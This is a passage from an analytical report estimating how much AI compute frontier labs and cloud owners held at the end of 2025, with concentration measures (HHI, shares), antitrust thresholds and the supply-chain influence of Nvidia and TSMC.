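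The cloud bills are harder to reconcile with the memo. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, about 42% as much as OpenAI, but the memo puts Anthropic's power at about 75% of OpenAI's.

Timing could explain some of the gap, because the power figures describe the end of December and the bills cover a whole year. But if growth was steady, timing explains little. Anthropic's spending grew 2.7-fold, only slightly faster than OpenAI's, so steady growth would put its spending rate at the end of the year at about $10.8 billion, or 44% of OpenAI's. Timing could explain much more only if Anthropic's growth was concentrated in the last few months.

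Differences between chips explain a bit more of the gap. Trainium2 does less arithmetic per watt than Blackwell, so Anthropic had 68% of OpenAI's H100e rather than 75%. Price alone would explain the rest if Anthropic paid about $1.03 per H100e-hour and OpenAI paid about $1.60. A discount of that size is possible because Amazon's and Google's own chips are cheap to run. SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and operate than a GB200 of similar speed. The memo and the press reports on spending may also have used different accounting.

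If Anthropic instead paid OpenAI's rate of $1.70, its spending would have rented only about 720,000 H100e. The two Amazon campuses would account for almost all of that, leaving hardly any for Anthropic's Nvidia chips and TPUs. The higher estimate is therefore more convincing, and OpenAI's bias can't explain why the memo's figure is higher than the cloud bills suggest.

Anthropic's growth rate is less certain than its size. For the end of 2024, Epoch AI has only spending data, which give an estimate of 209,000 H100e. Comparing this with the power-based estimate of 1.19 million a year later implies 5.7-fold growth. Using spending for both dates, with the $1.70 price for 2025, implies about 3.5-fold growth.

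### Labs inside larger companies

For DeepMind, the researchers start with Google's fleet of about 5 million H100e and take off the chips that were not yet running, which leaves 3.42 million. The half of Google's compute that its finance chief says goes to the cloud business isn't all for outside customers, because it includes the Gemini models that businesses use through Google Cloud. Epoch AI attributes 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half to DeepMind:

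0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

The result is 1.58 million H100e, about a third of what Google owns. Roughly 1.6 million of the remaining H100e were awaiting installation, and 1.8 million served cloud customers, advertising, search and Google's other products.

The 35% and 57% are the weakest inputs. Their 90% ranges are 20% to 61% and 40% to 81%, and the researchers say both involve significant guesswork. One reason to think DeepMind's share is large is that Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported $16.8 billion of "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025, mostly shared AI research. That is close to the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development, and Google gets more compute for each dollar because it uses its own chips. But Alphabet's figure also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy.

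SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute. If half of Google's compute went to internal use, as the finance chief's even split implies, that training would have taken 80% of the internal half and left little for consumer Gemini, search and advertising. The two figures are hard to reconcile, though she may have been measuring power or dollars rather than computing capacity.

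Small changes in these inputs would put DeepMind ahead of OpenAI. DeepMind would match OpenAI if it used 51% of Google's running fleet instead of 46%. In May, Epoch AI estimated that about 4 million of Google's H100e were running. If DeepMind used 46% of those, it would be using 1.84 million H100e, enough for first place.

Meta owned 2.31 million H100e, of which about 1.72 million were running. Epoch AI estimates that Superintelligence Labs used 52% of the running compute, with a range of 33% to 81%. Adding about 91,000 H100e of rented compute brings the lab's total to just under a million. Most of Meta's other running compute was used for the recommender systems behind its feeds and advertisements.

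Meta said early in 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, which includes recommender systems. This only loosely limits the lab's share. If 70% of capital spending went to AI and 51% to the core business, the 30% not spent on AI could all have been part of the core business. Recommender systems could then have taken as little as 21% of the total, or 30% of the AI spending. Industry analysts put the lab and the recommender systems at roughly half each, and the estimate mostly follows them.

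SpaceXAI's usage is simpler to estimate because it used all of Colossus 1 and 2 itself until May 2026. The two sites had 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and smaller sites and rented chips added about 61,000. The launch announcement gives the total as 615,000. The documentation gives 635,000, probably because that figure assumes a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's next group of chips was already running.

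Better disclosure would remove much of this guesswork. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute, which would most improve the estimates for Google and Meta.

### Shares of the world's compute

A developer's running chips should be compared with the world's running chips, not with everything sold. The developers' shares of the running total depend on whether installation takes one quarter (16 million H100e) or two (12 million):

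| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 | 4% | 5% |
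| **All five** | **6,147,000** | | **38%** | **51%** |

The intervals for OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute overlap, but Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic had less. Anthropic ranks below OpenAI in both the memo and the cloud bills, and OpenAI raised about 50% more money in 2025.

Assuming a one-quarter lag, Epoch AI's finding that the five developers together used less than half of the world's compute is fairly safe. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the developers together probably used between 5 and 7.5 million H100e, or 31% to 47% of the world's running compute.

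The 51% in the last column mixes two assumptions about how long installation takes. If it takes two quarters, fewer of Google's and Meta's chips were running too. Applying that lag to them lowers the five developers' total to about 5.7 million, or 47% of 12 million. This is consistent with the finding that their share is under half, but the margin is too small to be sure.

### Counting each rented chip once

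Adding owners' totals to renters' totals counts rented chips twice, as at Abilene. For example, Google and Amazon supplied nearly all of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Adding Google's 5 million H100e, Amazon's 2.5 million and Anthropic's 1.19 million gives 8.7 million, but the actual total is about 7.5 million.

There can also be another company between a chip's owner and the AI developer using it. Microsoft is almost certainly the unnamed customer that provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and it also rents compute to OpenAI. The same chip could therefore be in CoreWeave's fleet, Microsoft's cloud and OpenAI's 1.74 million. The table leaves out Microsoft's own use because Epoch AI knows little about the size of Microsoft's frontier AI work.

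For a company that both owns and rents, an analyst can use this formula:

compute used by the lab = running chips owned − chips rented out − other internal uses + chips rented in

The estimate for SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, uses almost every term in the calculation. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, but its deal with Anthropic left only around 1.1 million for its own lab. In October it was due to start renting 110,000 GPUs, about 280,000 H100e, to Google. It also has a smaller deal with the startup Reflection AI. SpaceXAI probably still rents some chips from Oracle. Google also rents its own chips to Anthropic and Meta.

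Signed contracts are a poor guide to the last term in the formula. In late 2025, Meta made deals with Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and the neocloud Nebius worth perhaps $7 to $8 billion a year. But CoreWeave's accounts for early 2026 show that only two customers each accounted for more than 10% of its revenue, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most about $800 million a year, a third of the contract's full rate. Epoch AI estimates a 25% chance that Meta was renting nothing at the end of 2025.

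Another problem is whether to count the compute used when cloud companies sell access to a developer's models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models, and Anthropic pays for the computation and books all the revenue. Epoch AI includes this compute in Anthropic's total and estimates that it makes up roughly 10%. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models, but it pays for the chips itself. Microsoft gave OpenAI 20% of the revenue until a new agreement in April 2026, and now gives it none. The explorer leaves this compute out of OpenAI's total, although it could be up to 25% as large as OpenAI's own fleet.

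The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic therefore depends on how compute for hosted models is counted. By the published figures, Anthropic had 68% as much compute as OpenAI. That falls to about 62% if hosted models are excluded for both companies, and to as little as 55% if all of them are included. Excluding them is better for judging who could train a large model, because OpenAI can't move Microsoft's chips to research, but including them is better for measuring how much of the world's compute runs each developer's models.

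Adding Microsoft's hosted compute could also overturn the finding that the five developers use less than half. With the two-quarter lag, their share would rise from 47% to as much as 51%.

### What 2026 has added

Anthropic used to be less well documented than OpenAI, but that changed when it filed for a stock market listing. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

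Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of the year at $8.9 billion, with less than a third estimated to be for serving customers. The third quarter alone cost more than that. Earlier press reports had suggested $3 billion for the first quarter and $6 billion for the second, which add up to almost exactly the same six-month total. This is some reason to trust the reported figures for 2025 as well.

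Converting this spending into chips is harder than it was for 2025. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that $5 billion of its third-quarter compute came from short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. One recent deal, between Google and SpaceX, works out at about $4.50 per H100e-hour ($920 million a month for 110,000 Blackwell chips), nearly three times what OpenAI seems to have paid in 2025.

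If Anthropic was spending $40 billion a year on compute at $1.60 per H100e-hour, it would have 2.9 million H100e. If half of that money went on compute at $4.50 per H100e-hour and the rest at $1.60, it would have 1.9 million. Both estimates are well above the 1.19 million it had at the end of 2025, but the difference of a million between them comes entirely from the assumed price.

Long-term commitments are even less useful for measuring current use, because much of the hardware they cover isn't running yet. Anthropic's commitments come to about $895 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). By the end of June, it had signed $321 billion of leases that had not started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). OpenAI gave investors a compute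 target of $856 billion in July, up from $600 billion in February (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

Anthropic's suppliers are also becoming more varied. A draft of the filing that Parekh describes listed about $111 billion for Google's cloud, $110 billion for Amazon's, $31 billion for Microsoft's and over $160 billion for TPUs from Broadcom. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains that some of those TPUs will belong to a company that investors set up to buy the racks and lease them to Anthropic for five years. An estimate of use credits all of these chips to Anthropic once they are running, whoever owns them.

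OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. If Anthropic spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, it will spend about $29 billion for the year, or 58% of OpenAI's total, up from 42%. Part of that increase comes from higher prices rather than more chips.

OpenAI is also adding chips from companies other than Nvidia. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI will rent 457 megawatts of AMD chips from the cloud company TensorWave over six years. That is about a quarter of the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so researchers will no longer be able to assume that its fleet matches Nvidia's sales.

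OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. In May, Epoch AI calculated that if the compute behind a 20% share quadrupled each year while the world's stock tripled, the share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

Forecasts for 2026 roughly fit the start of that path. Some outside analysts expect each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, which Epoch AI takes to mean about four times as much compute. Together they would have around 12 million H100e. If the world's running stock grows 2.7-fold, to 43 million, their share will be about 27%. Their combined annual revenue rate rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by August (Epoch AI, 2026), enough to support at least some of this growth.

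The 80% figure is a calculation, not a forecast. As the two companies take up more of the world's compute, their fleets can grow only about as fast as chip production. Epoch AI estimates that sustaining fourfold growth after that point would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from roughly $1 trillion.

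## Calculating concentration and testing for a monopoly

The combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic is a concentration ratio, the simplest measure of how much of something a few holders have. Economists usually pair it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which includes every holder and ranges from near 0 to 10,000. For AI compute, the index is about 1,250 among owners, over 5,000 among countries and probably below 600 among users.

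### The two measures

Let s₁ be the largest holder's percentage share, s₂ the next largest, and so on. The five-holder concentration ratio and the HHI are:

CR₅ = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + … + sₙ²

The concentration ratio doesn't show how the leaders divide their combined share. If five companies hold 71%, each could have 14.2%, or one could have 67% and the others 1% each. The ratio is the same, but the five contribute about 1,010 to the HHI in the first case and 4,490 in the second.

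Squaring the shares gives large holders much more weight than small ones. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same HHI, so an HHI of 1,250 corresponds to eight equal companies. But one company with 35% and thousands of tiny rivals would have almost the same HHI, so checking for a single dominant company also requires looking at the largest share.

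Neither measure shows how often the leaders change, because each describes concentration on a single date. According to Epoch AI's list of record holders, the title of largest AI data center changed hands seven times between August 2024 and May 2026, among sites of Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

### Owners

It is possible to put limits on the HHI without knowing every share. Suppose an analyst knows only that Google leads with 25% and that the five hyperscalers have 71%. The other four then have 46% between them. The index is lowest if they split it equally, at 11.5% each, and everyone else is tiny:

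25² + 4 × 11.5² = 1,154

The index is highest if the other four companies' shares are as unequal as possible. None can be larger than Google, so one has 25%, another has the remaining 21%, and two have almost nothing. The five companies then contribute 25² + 25² + 21² = 1,691. If no other owner has more than 4%, roughly CoreWeave's share, the remaining 29% can add at most 113 (seven owners with 4% and one with 1%). The HHI is therefore between about 1,150 and 1,800.

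The actual shares narrow this a lot. These come from Epoch AI's ownership data for the end of 2025, with its corrected world total of 20.2 million H100e:

| Owner | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 24.8% | 615 |
| Microsoft | 17.3% | 299 |
| Amazon | 12.4% | 154 |
| Meta | 11.1% | 123 |
| Oracle | 5.2% | 27 |
| CoreWeave | 4.2% | 18 |
| SpaceXAI | 2.7% | 7 |
| **Total** | **77.7%** | **1,243** |

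The other 22.3% belongs to Chinese companies and to smaller owners elsewhere. If none of them is larger than SpaceXAI, they add no more than 60 points to the index, so it is between 1,240 and 1,300. Treating all Chinese companies as one owner, on the theory that their government could direct them, would add only 27 points.

Google contributes about half of the index. The shares have to come from the same release. The original world total of 21.2 million counted Oracle's chips twice, and using it would reduce the listed owners' contribution to about 1,130, below the minimum calculated above.

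Counting the chips missing from the data could lower the result. If they provide 10% of the world's compute and belong to many small owners, Google's share falls to about 22% and the index to roughly 1,000. But some of the missing chips are Meta's and Microsoft's own designs, so the actual drop would be smaller.

### Countries and users

The United States accounts for almost all of the country-level index. Epoch AI estimates that it has 72% of the compute acquired since 2022 and that China has about 10%, which gives 72² + 10² = 5,284. The remaining 18% adds almost nothing if it is spread across many countries, and 164 if two countries hold all of it, with 10% and 8%. The index is therefore between about 5,300 and 5,450.

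This narrow range holds only if the American share is exactly 72%. Each percentage point in that share changes the index by about 145. If the United States had 68% at the end of 2025, as the figures for the first half of 2026 imply, the index was between roughly 4,700 and 4,950.

The five developers covered by Epoch AI's user estimates each had between 4% and 11% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, assuming installation takes one quarter. Their squared shares add up to about 330. Even if every other user were as large as SpaceXAI's lab, the index would be about 570.

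| Compute divided by | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, end of 2025 | Google, 25% | 1,240–1,300 | 8 |
| Country, acquired since 2022 | United States, 72% | 5,300–5,450 | just under 2 |
| User, end of 2025 | OpenAI, 11% | 330–570 | 18–30 |

Part of the gap between the rows arises because a country is a group of companies, and combining holders into a group always raises the HHI. The American 72% belongs to at least seven large, competing owners, so the country HHI overstates how concentrated decisions about the chips are, unless the US government makes those decisions.

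The same choice affects the ranking of users. If we count the whole company as the user, not just its frontier lab, Google used about 2.3 million H100e, excluding what it provided to outside cloud customers, and Meta used about 1.8 million. Both would rank ahead of OpenAI, at 1.74 million. The five users' contribution to the index would rise from 330 to about 530, which is still low.

### Changing the denominator

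"All AI compute" is a sensible default, but someone interested in frontier models might prefer to leave out old chips, small sites or recommender systems. Each choice changes the leader or its share:

| What the total includes | Leader | Leader's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | Google | 25% | 1,240–1,300 |
| Nvidia's data center sales in 2025 | Microsoft | 21% | 830–1,000 |
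| Known large sites running in early June 2026 | Google | 22% | about 1,450 |
| Five largest sites, end of November 2026 | SpaceXAI | 30% | about 2,150 |
| Compute used by five frontier developers, end of 2025 | OpenAI | 28% | about 2,220 |

Counting only Nvidia's 2025 sales, most of which were Blackwells when measured in H100e, excludes Google's biggest advantage, its own TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Google bought about 9% of what Nvidia sold that year, less than half as much as Microsoft.

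Google's share is larger if the count includes every designer's newest chips. About 4 million H100e of AI chips were sold in the last quarter of 2025. At growth of 2.5 times a year, sales would reach about 8 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, and the 2 million H100e of TPUs that Broadcom shipped in that quarter would be 25% of the total. Adding Google's likely Nvidia purchases and subtracting Anthropic's TPUs gives Google a share of 26% to 30%, only slightly more than its share of the older stock.

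The row for known sites comes from adding up the site-by-site table that Epoch AI published in June, after removing the duplicate entry for Google's Omaha site. SpaceXAI has 11% of that total, four times its share in the ownership data. The gap is probably due mainly to the database's bias towards companies with a few very large sites, although SpaceXAI also grew quickly in early 2026.

Any list of five holders has an HHI of at least 2,000, the value for five equal shares of 20%. The indexes of 2,150 and 2,220 in the last two rows therefore mean that the five holders are close to equal, not that one dominates, even though these rows look much more concentrated than the first.

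The user estimates leave out Chinese developers, and including them would also lower OpenAI's 28% share. If all of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese users can access went to frontier models, the share would fall to 19%. Much of that compute is surely used for other work, so the true share is between 19% and 28%.

### How errors affect a claim to first place

As with Microsoft and Meta, a company's lead can be more certain than its total. If a and b are the standard deviations of the errors in two companies' estimates, and ρ is the correlation between those errors, the standard deviation of the error in the difference is:

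√(a² + b² − 2ρab)

Errors that tend to go in the same direction make ρ positive, which shrinks the result.

The estimate for OpenAI is 553,000 H100e higher than the estimate for Anthropic. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 90% intervals imply standard deviations of about 284,000 for OpenAI and 266,000 for Anthropic. If the two errors are uncorrelated, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of 389,000, and there is about an 8% chance that Anthropic had more. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation falls to 276,000 and the chance to about 2%. Some correlation is likely, because both estimates convert electrical power into chips and use similar assumptions about Nvidia's hardware. Its exact size is a guess, but the correlation helps explain why Epoch AI is almost certain that OpenAI was ahead.

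When a lead is very small, correlation between the errors in the two companies' estimates does little to make it more certain. OpenAI is only 160,000 H100e ahead of DeepMind, and the estimate for DeepMind is much less certain than the one for OpenAI. DeepMind has about a 39% chance of actually being ahead if the errors are unrelated, and about a 35% chance if their correlation is 0.5.

An error in a company's chip count also changes the world total, which partly offsets the effect on the company's share. If Google's TPUs are at the low end of Epoch AI's interval, 3.1 million H100e instead of almost 4 million, both Google's total and the world's fall by about 0.8 million. Google's share drops to 21.6%. Keeping the world total fixed would understate it at 20.8%. At the high end of the interval, Google's share is 26.9%. The HHI ranges from about 1,150 to 1,320 across the interval, so even a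 large error in the TPU estimate would not make ownership look highly concentrated.

### What the law would call it

American merger rules have used the HHI since 1982. According to the US Department of Justice, that year's guidelines classed markets with an HHI between 1,000 and 1,800 as "moderately concentrated" and those above 1,800 as "highly concentrated". The 2010 guidelines were more lenient, raising the upper threshold to 2,500, but the 2023 guidelines returned it to 1,800 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). US antitrust agencies now presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or creates a company with more than 30% of the market.

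These rules survived the change of administration. Vedder's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden-Era Merger Guidelines* reports that the Trump administration's agencies endorsed them, though Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, left room for revisions. It advises companies to keep relying on them. Wohlleben (2025), in *The Structural Presumption*, also concludes that they appear to be here to stay.

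The index for ownership of AI compute is about 1,250, which is moderately concentrated under the 1982 guidelines. It would have been unconcentrated under the 2010 guidelines, which started the moderate band at 1,500. The country index is almost three times the current threshold for high concentration, but competition law has no concentration test for countries.

A high HHI doesn't mean that any company is a monopolist, and US courts usually require a much larger market share than the merger rules do. In the Alcoa case of 1945, which courts still cite, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% was enough for a monopoly, that 60% or 64% was doubtful, and that 33% certainly was not. The National Law Review reports that the merger guidelines use a lower threshold for mergers between companies at different stages of a supply chain, defining monopoly power as a share above 50%.

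The comparable term in the European Union is dominance. Since the AKZO judgment of 1991, the Court of Justice has treated a market share of 50% or more as evidence of dominance except in unusual circumstances. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), adopted in September, follow the case law. Crowell's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026) reports that the Commission considers dominance generally unlikely below 40%, but doesn't rule it out, especially in digital markets.

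Google's 25% share is too low to meet any of these tests for a monopoly. If the United States were a company, its 72% share would fall between what Hand considered doubtful and what he considered sufficient. Nvidia is the company closest to a monopoly, with about two-thirds of the compute sold, but as a supplier rather than an owner.

### Why these tests fit imperfectly

Competition authorities begin by defining a market, meaning a group of products that customers would switch between if one became more expensive. The world's stock of AI compute is not a market in this sense, because Meta keeps its chips for itself and a developer can't rent them instead of Microsoft's. Meta would have no share of a market for rented compute. Google might not have the largest share, since only about half of its compute goes to its cloud business and nobody outside Microsoft knows how much Microsoft rents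 out.

Competition law and assessments of strategic capacity also have different aims. The European Commission lists lower prices, choice, quality and innovation as the benefits of competition. It also says the law lets a company become dominant on its merits but not abuse that position. Someone worried about strategic capacity wants to know what a holder could do with its compute, including things that would not hurt any customer. Training a far more capable model than anyone else's could be one of them.

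The absolute amount of compute often matters more than the share for that purpose. OpenAI's 11% of the running compute was enough for dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. If every company's fleet tripled, the shares and the HHI would stay the same, but each company could train a much larger model. Shares also don't show how compute is used, since a company with half of the world's compute could use nearly all of it to rank advertisements.

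The thresholds are rough even for predicting prices. Wohlleben finds that rules based only on the change in the HHI may do better than the 2023 guidelines at detecting mergers that let one company raise prices by itself. A stricter rule did not appear to help detect mergers that make it easier for several companies to coordinate.

Collective dominance, a separate concept in European law that covers coordination between companies, could in principle apply to the hyperscalers' combined 71%. For companies without contractual links, the European Commission looks at whether they can reach common terms, check that everyone follows them and punish those that don't, and whether outsiders are too weak to disrupt the arrangement. The five hyperscalers don't look much like such a group, because they are racing to outbuild each other. Their combined share still helps show how many companies a government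 would have to regulate to reach most of the world's compute.

The legal tests are useful mainly because they consider more than market share. The Commission also considers how hard it is for rivals to enter or expand, and whether large customers have enough bargaining power to resist a dominant firm. A 30% share that rivals can't erode may be more worrying than a 50% share in an industry where the stock of compute nearly triples every year.

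### How far the leaders are from half

Half of the compute sold by the end of 2025 was 10.1 million H100e, about twice what Google owned. Google could reach half by buying 5.1 million H100e from other owners. If it bought new chips instead, and nobody else bought any, it would need 10.2 million H100e, because each new chip also adds to the total. That is about three-quarters of the compute sold worldwide in 2025.

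No merger of two owners would reach half. When two companies with shares a and b merge, the HHI rises by 2ab:

| Google merges with | Combined share | Rise in HHI | New HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 42.1% | 858 | 2,101 |
| Amazon | 37.2% | 615 | 1,858 |
| Meta | 35.9% | 551 | 1,794 |
| Oracle | 30.0% | 258 | 1,501 |

If AI compute were a market, American agencies would presume that the first three mergers were illegal. The merger with Meta would leave the HHI just short of 1,800, but the combined share would be well over 30%. The merger with Oracle is too close to call. A merger of Microsoft and Amazon would fall just below both thresholds, with a combined share of 29.7% and an HHI of about 1,670, but the ownership estimates are not nearly accurate enough to rely on a margin of 0.3 percentage points.

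Google would have to combine with Microsoft and either Amazon (54.5%) or Meta (53.2%) to pass half. Google, Amazon and Meta together would have 48.3%.

Faster growth is the other route. If a company with share s multiplies its compute by g each year while everyone else's grows by r, it reaches half after:

years = ln((1 − s) ÷ s) ÷ ln(g ÷ r)

If Google's stock of AI compute quadrupled every year while everyone else's tripled, it would take about 3.9 years from the end of 2025. If Google's grew only 10% faster than the rest, it would take almost 12 years.

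Google does not appear to be buying enough compute to own half of the world's stock by the end of 2026 or 2027. To own half of the roughly 53 million H100e expected by the end of 2026, it would need about 65% of that year's sales. If sales keep growing at the same rate, reaching half by the end of 2027 would take about 54% of all the compute sold in 2026 and 2027. Google's estimated share of sales in the third quarter of 2026 was 26% to 30%. If it keeps buying 30% of new chips, its share of the stock will approach 30% but not exceed it.

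The United States already has well over half of the compute acquired by mid-2026. For its share to fall to 50%, other countries would have to add about 14.5 million H100e while it added none, which is more than the whole world bought in 2025. If the United States keeps receiving 78% of new compute, as it did in the first half of 2026, its share will level off at 78%.

Even if all five frontier developers had merged, they would probably have used less than half of the running compute at the end of 2025. If the total includes only the compute those five used, OpenAI and DeepMind together would have more than half (54%), while OpenAI and Anthropic would have 48%.

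Epoch AI's calculation that OpenAI and Anthropic could reach about 80% of the world's AI compute within five years depends on whether their growth is compared with growth in the total or in everyone else's compute. The calculation assumes that the total, which includes their own compute, triples each year. As their share rises, everyone else's compute has to grow more slowly, by only 28% in the fifth year. If everyone else's compute kept tripling every year instead, the two developers would have about 34% of the total after two and a half years and 51% after five.

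## Control over compute that ownership figures leave out

Google's 25% is a share of existing chips. Nvidia owns few chips, and TSMC and the US government own even fewer, but all three influence who gets new ones. Contracts can also take most decisions about a chip away from its owner.

### How fast a holder falls behind without new chips

Control over new supply would matter less if the stock of AI compute grew slowly. Suppose every supplier stops selling to a holder with share s and sells those chips to its rivals instead, so that the world's stock still grows by a factor of g each year. After t years, the holder's share is:

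share = s ÷ gᵗ

For a holder that starts with 25%, as Google did at the end of 2025, this gives:

| Growth of the world's stock per year | Share after one year | Share after two years | Time to lose half the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 22.7% | 20.7% | 7.3 years |
| 2.7 times | 9.3% | 3.4% | 8.4 months |
| 3 times | 8.3% | 2.8% | 7.6 months |

The middle row is close to the growth that recent sales imply for 2026. At that rate, a buyer that started with no compute and received every new chip for a year would own 63% of the world's total. Shares of inference capacity would change faster. At the 4.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI found for agentic inference, a company with a 25% share that added no capacity would fall to a little over 5% in a year.

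A company cut off from new chips would still have the hardware it holds. Google would have kept 5 million H100e, nearly three times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A cutoff does more damage to a company whose plans depend on chips not yet made. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. If that means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI had about 16% of that capacity at the end of 2025.

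Google gets most of its compute from its own TPUs, so it would take several suppliers to cut it off. Microsoft, by contrast, gets nearly all of its compute from Nvidia.

### What Nvidia can and can't decide

Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives these figures for the computing capacity that the main designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025:

| Designer | H100e shipped | Share |
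|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

Nvidia's share doesn't seem to have fallen since. Epoch AI expects the company to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, about 70% of the 33 million that the industry would add at recent growth rates, though the two numbers come from separate calculations. Google's designs have roughly kept their share too, at probably 22% to 25% of the compute sold in the third quarter of 2026.

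A chip designer sets its prices and, when chips are scarce, decides which customers get them first. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8%, so its products cost about $25 to make for every $100 in sales. A margin that high on $115.8 billion of revenue is good evidence of pricing power, although some of the margin is a reward for a better product.

Evidence on allocation is harder to find. The clearest sign of control would be Nvidia delaying a customer's chips because that customer had bought from a rival or designed its own, but outsiders would need order records or a customer's complaint to show this. The launch of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, provides a little evidence. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, reports the first racks shipping to CoreWeave, Google,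 Microsoft, Oracle and the neocloud Nebius. Amazon, which designs its own chips, is missing, but its buildings may not have been ready. Google is included despite being a much stronger competitor to Nvidia than Amazon is, so the list doesn't suggest that Nvidia punishes rivals.

Nvidia's choice of customers affects who owns compute. In the same quarter, it earned $60.1 billion from what it calls hyperscale customers and $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industry and other businesses. The second group's spending had almost tripled in a year, raising its share of data center revenue from about 31% to 44%. Nvidia has a commercial reason to welcome this shift, because neoclouds don't design competing chips. If the shift continues, it will limit how much more of the world's compute the hyperscalers can accumulate. The sales figures can't show whether Nvidia steered chips to smaller customers or those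 customers ordered more.

Nvidia has little control over chips it has already delivered. It could withhold software updates, repairs and spare parts, which would make the chips less useful over time, but their owner could keep running them. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch.

Large customers can also use custom chips as leverage against Nvidia. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, forecasts that servers with custom chips, such as Google's and Amazon's, will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026 and nearly 40% by 2030. SemiAnalysis argues in its analysis of Google's TPUv7 that buyers benefit from adopting TPUs even before turning one on, presumably because a credible alternative gets them better terms from Nvidia. According to CRN, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that the newest TPU at least roughly matches the performance of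 Nvidia's Vera Rubin, though he was promoting his own company's product.

Google doesn't fully control the supply of TPUs either. Epoch AI notes that Broadcom places the orders with TSMC.

### TSMC, ASML and the memory makers

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon compete with one another, but they depend on the same factories. TSMC had a record 72.5% of the revenue of all foundries, companies that make chips for other firms, in the second quarter, according to *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (Focus Taiwan, 2026). Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer, had 5.4%, according to *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026).

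These figures cover chips of every kind, including old designs for cars and appliances. TSMC's share is higher for the advanced processes that AI chips need. Epoch AI assumes about 90%, with a range of 85% to 95%.

In 2025, packaging and memory limited the supply of AI chips more than processor production did. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers used over 90% of both the world's high-bandwidth memory and the capacity for TSMC's advanced packaging, CoWoS, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. TSMC could therefore have made many more AI processors by making fewer for phones and laptops, but it had almost no spare capacity to package them.

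CoWoS capacity is growing quickly, though more slowly than compute. Industry benchmarks put it at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026. If it grew steadily between those dates, average capacity in 2026 is about 1.6 times that in 2025. For yearly additions of compute to grow 2.5 times, each wafer has to carry about 1.6 times as much computing capacity as in 2025.

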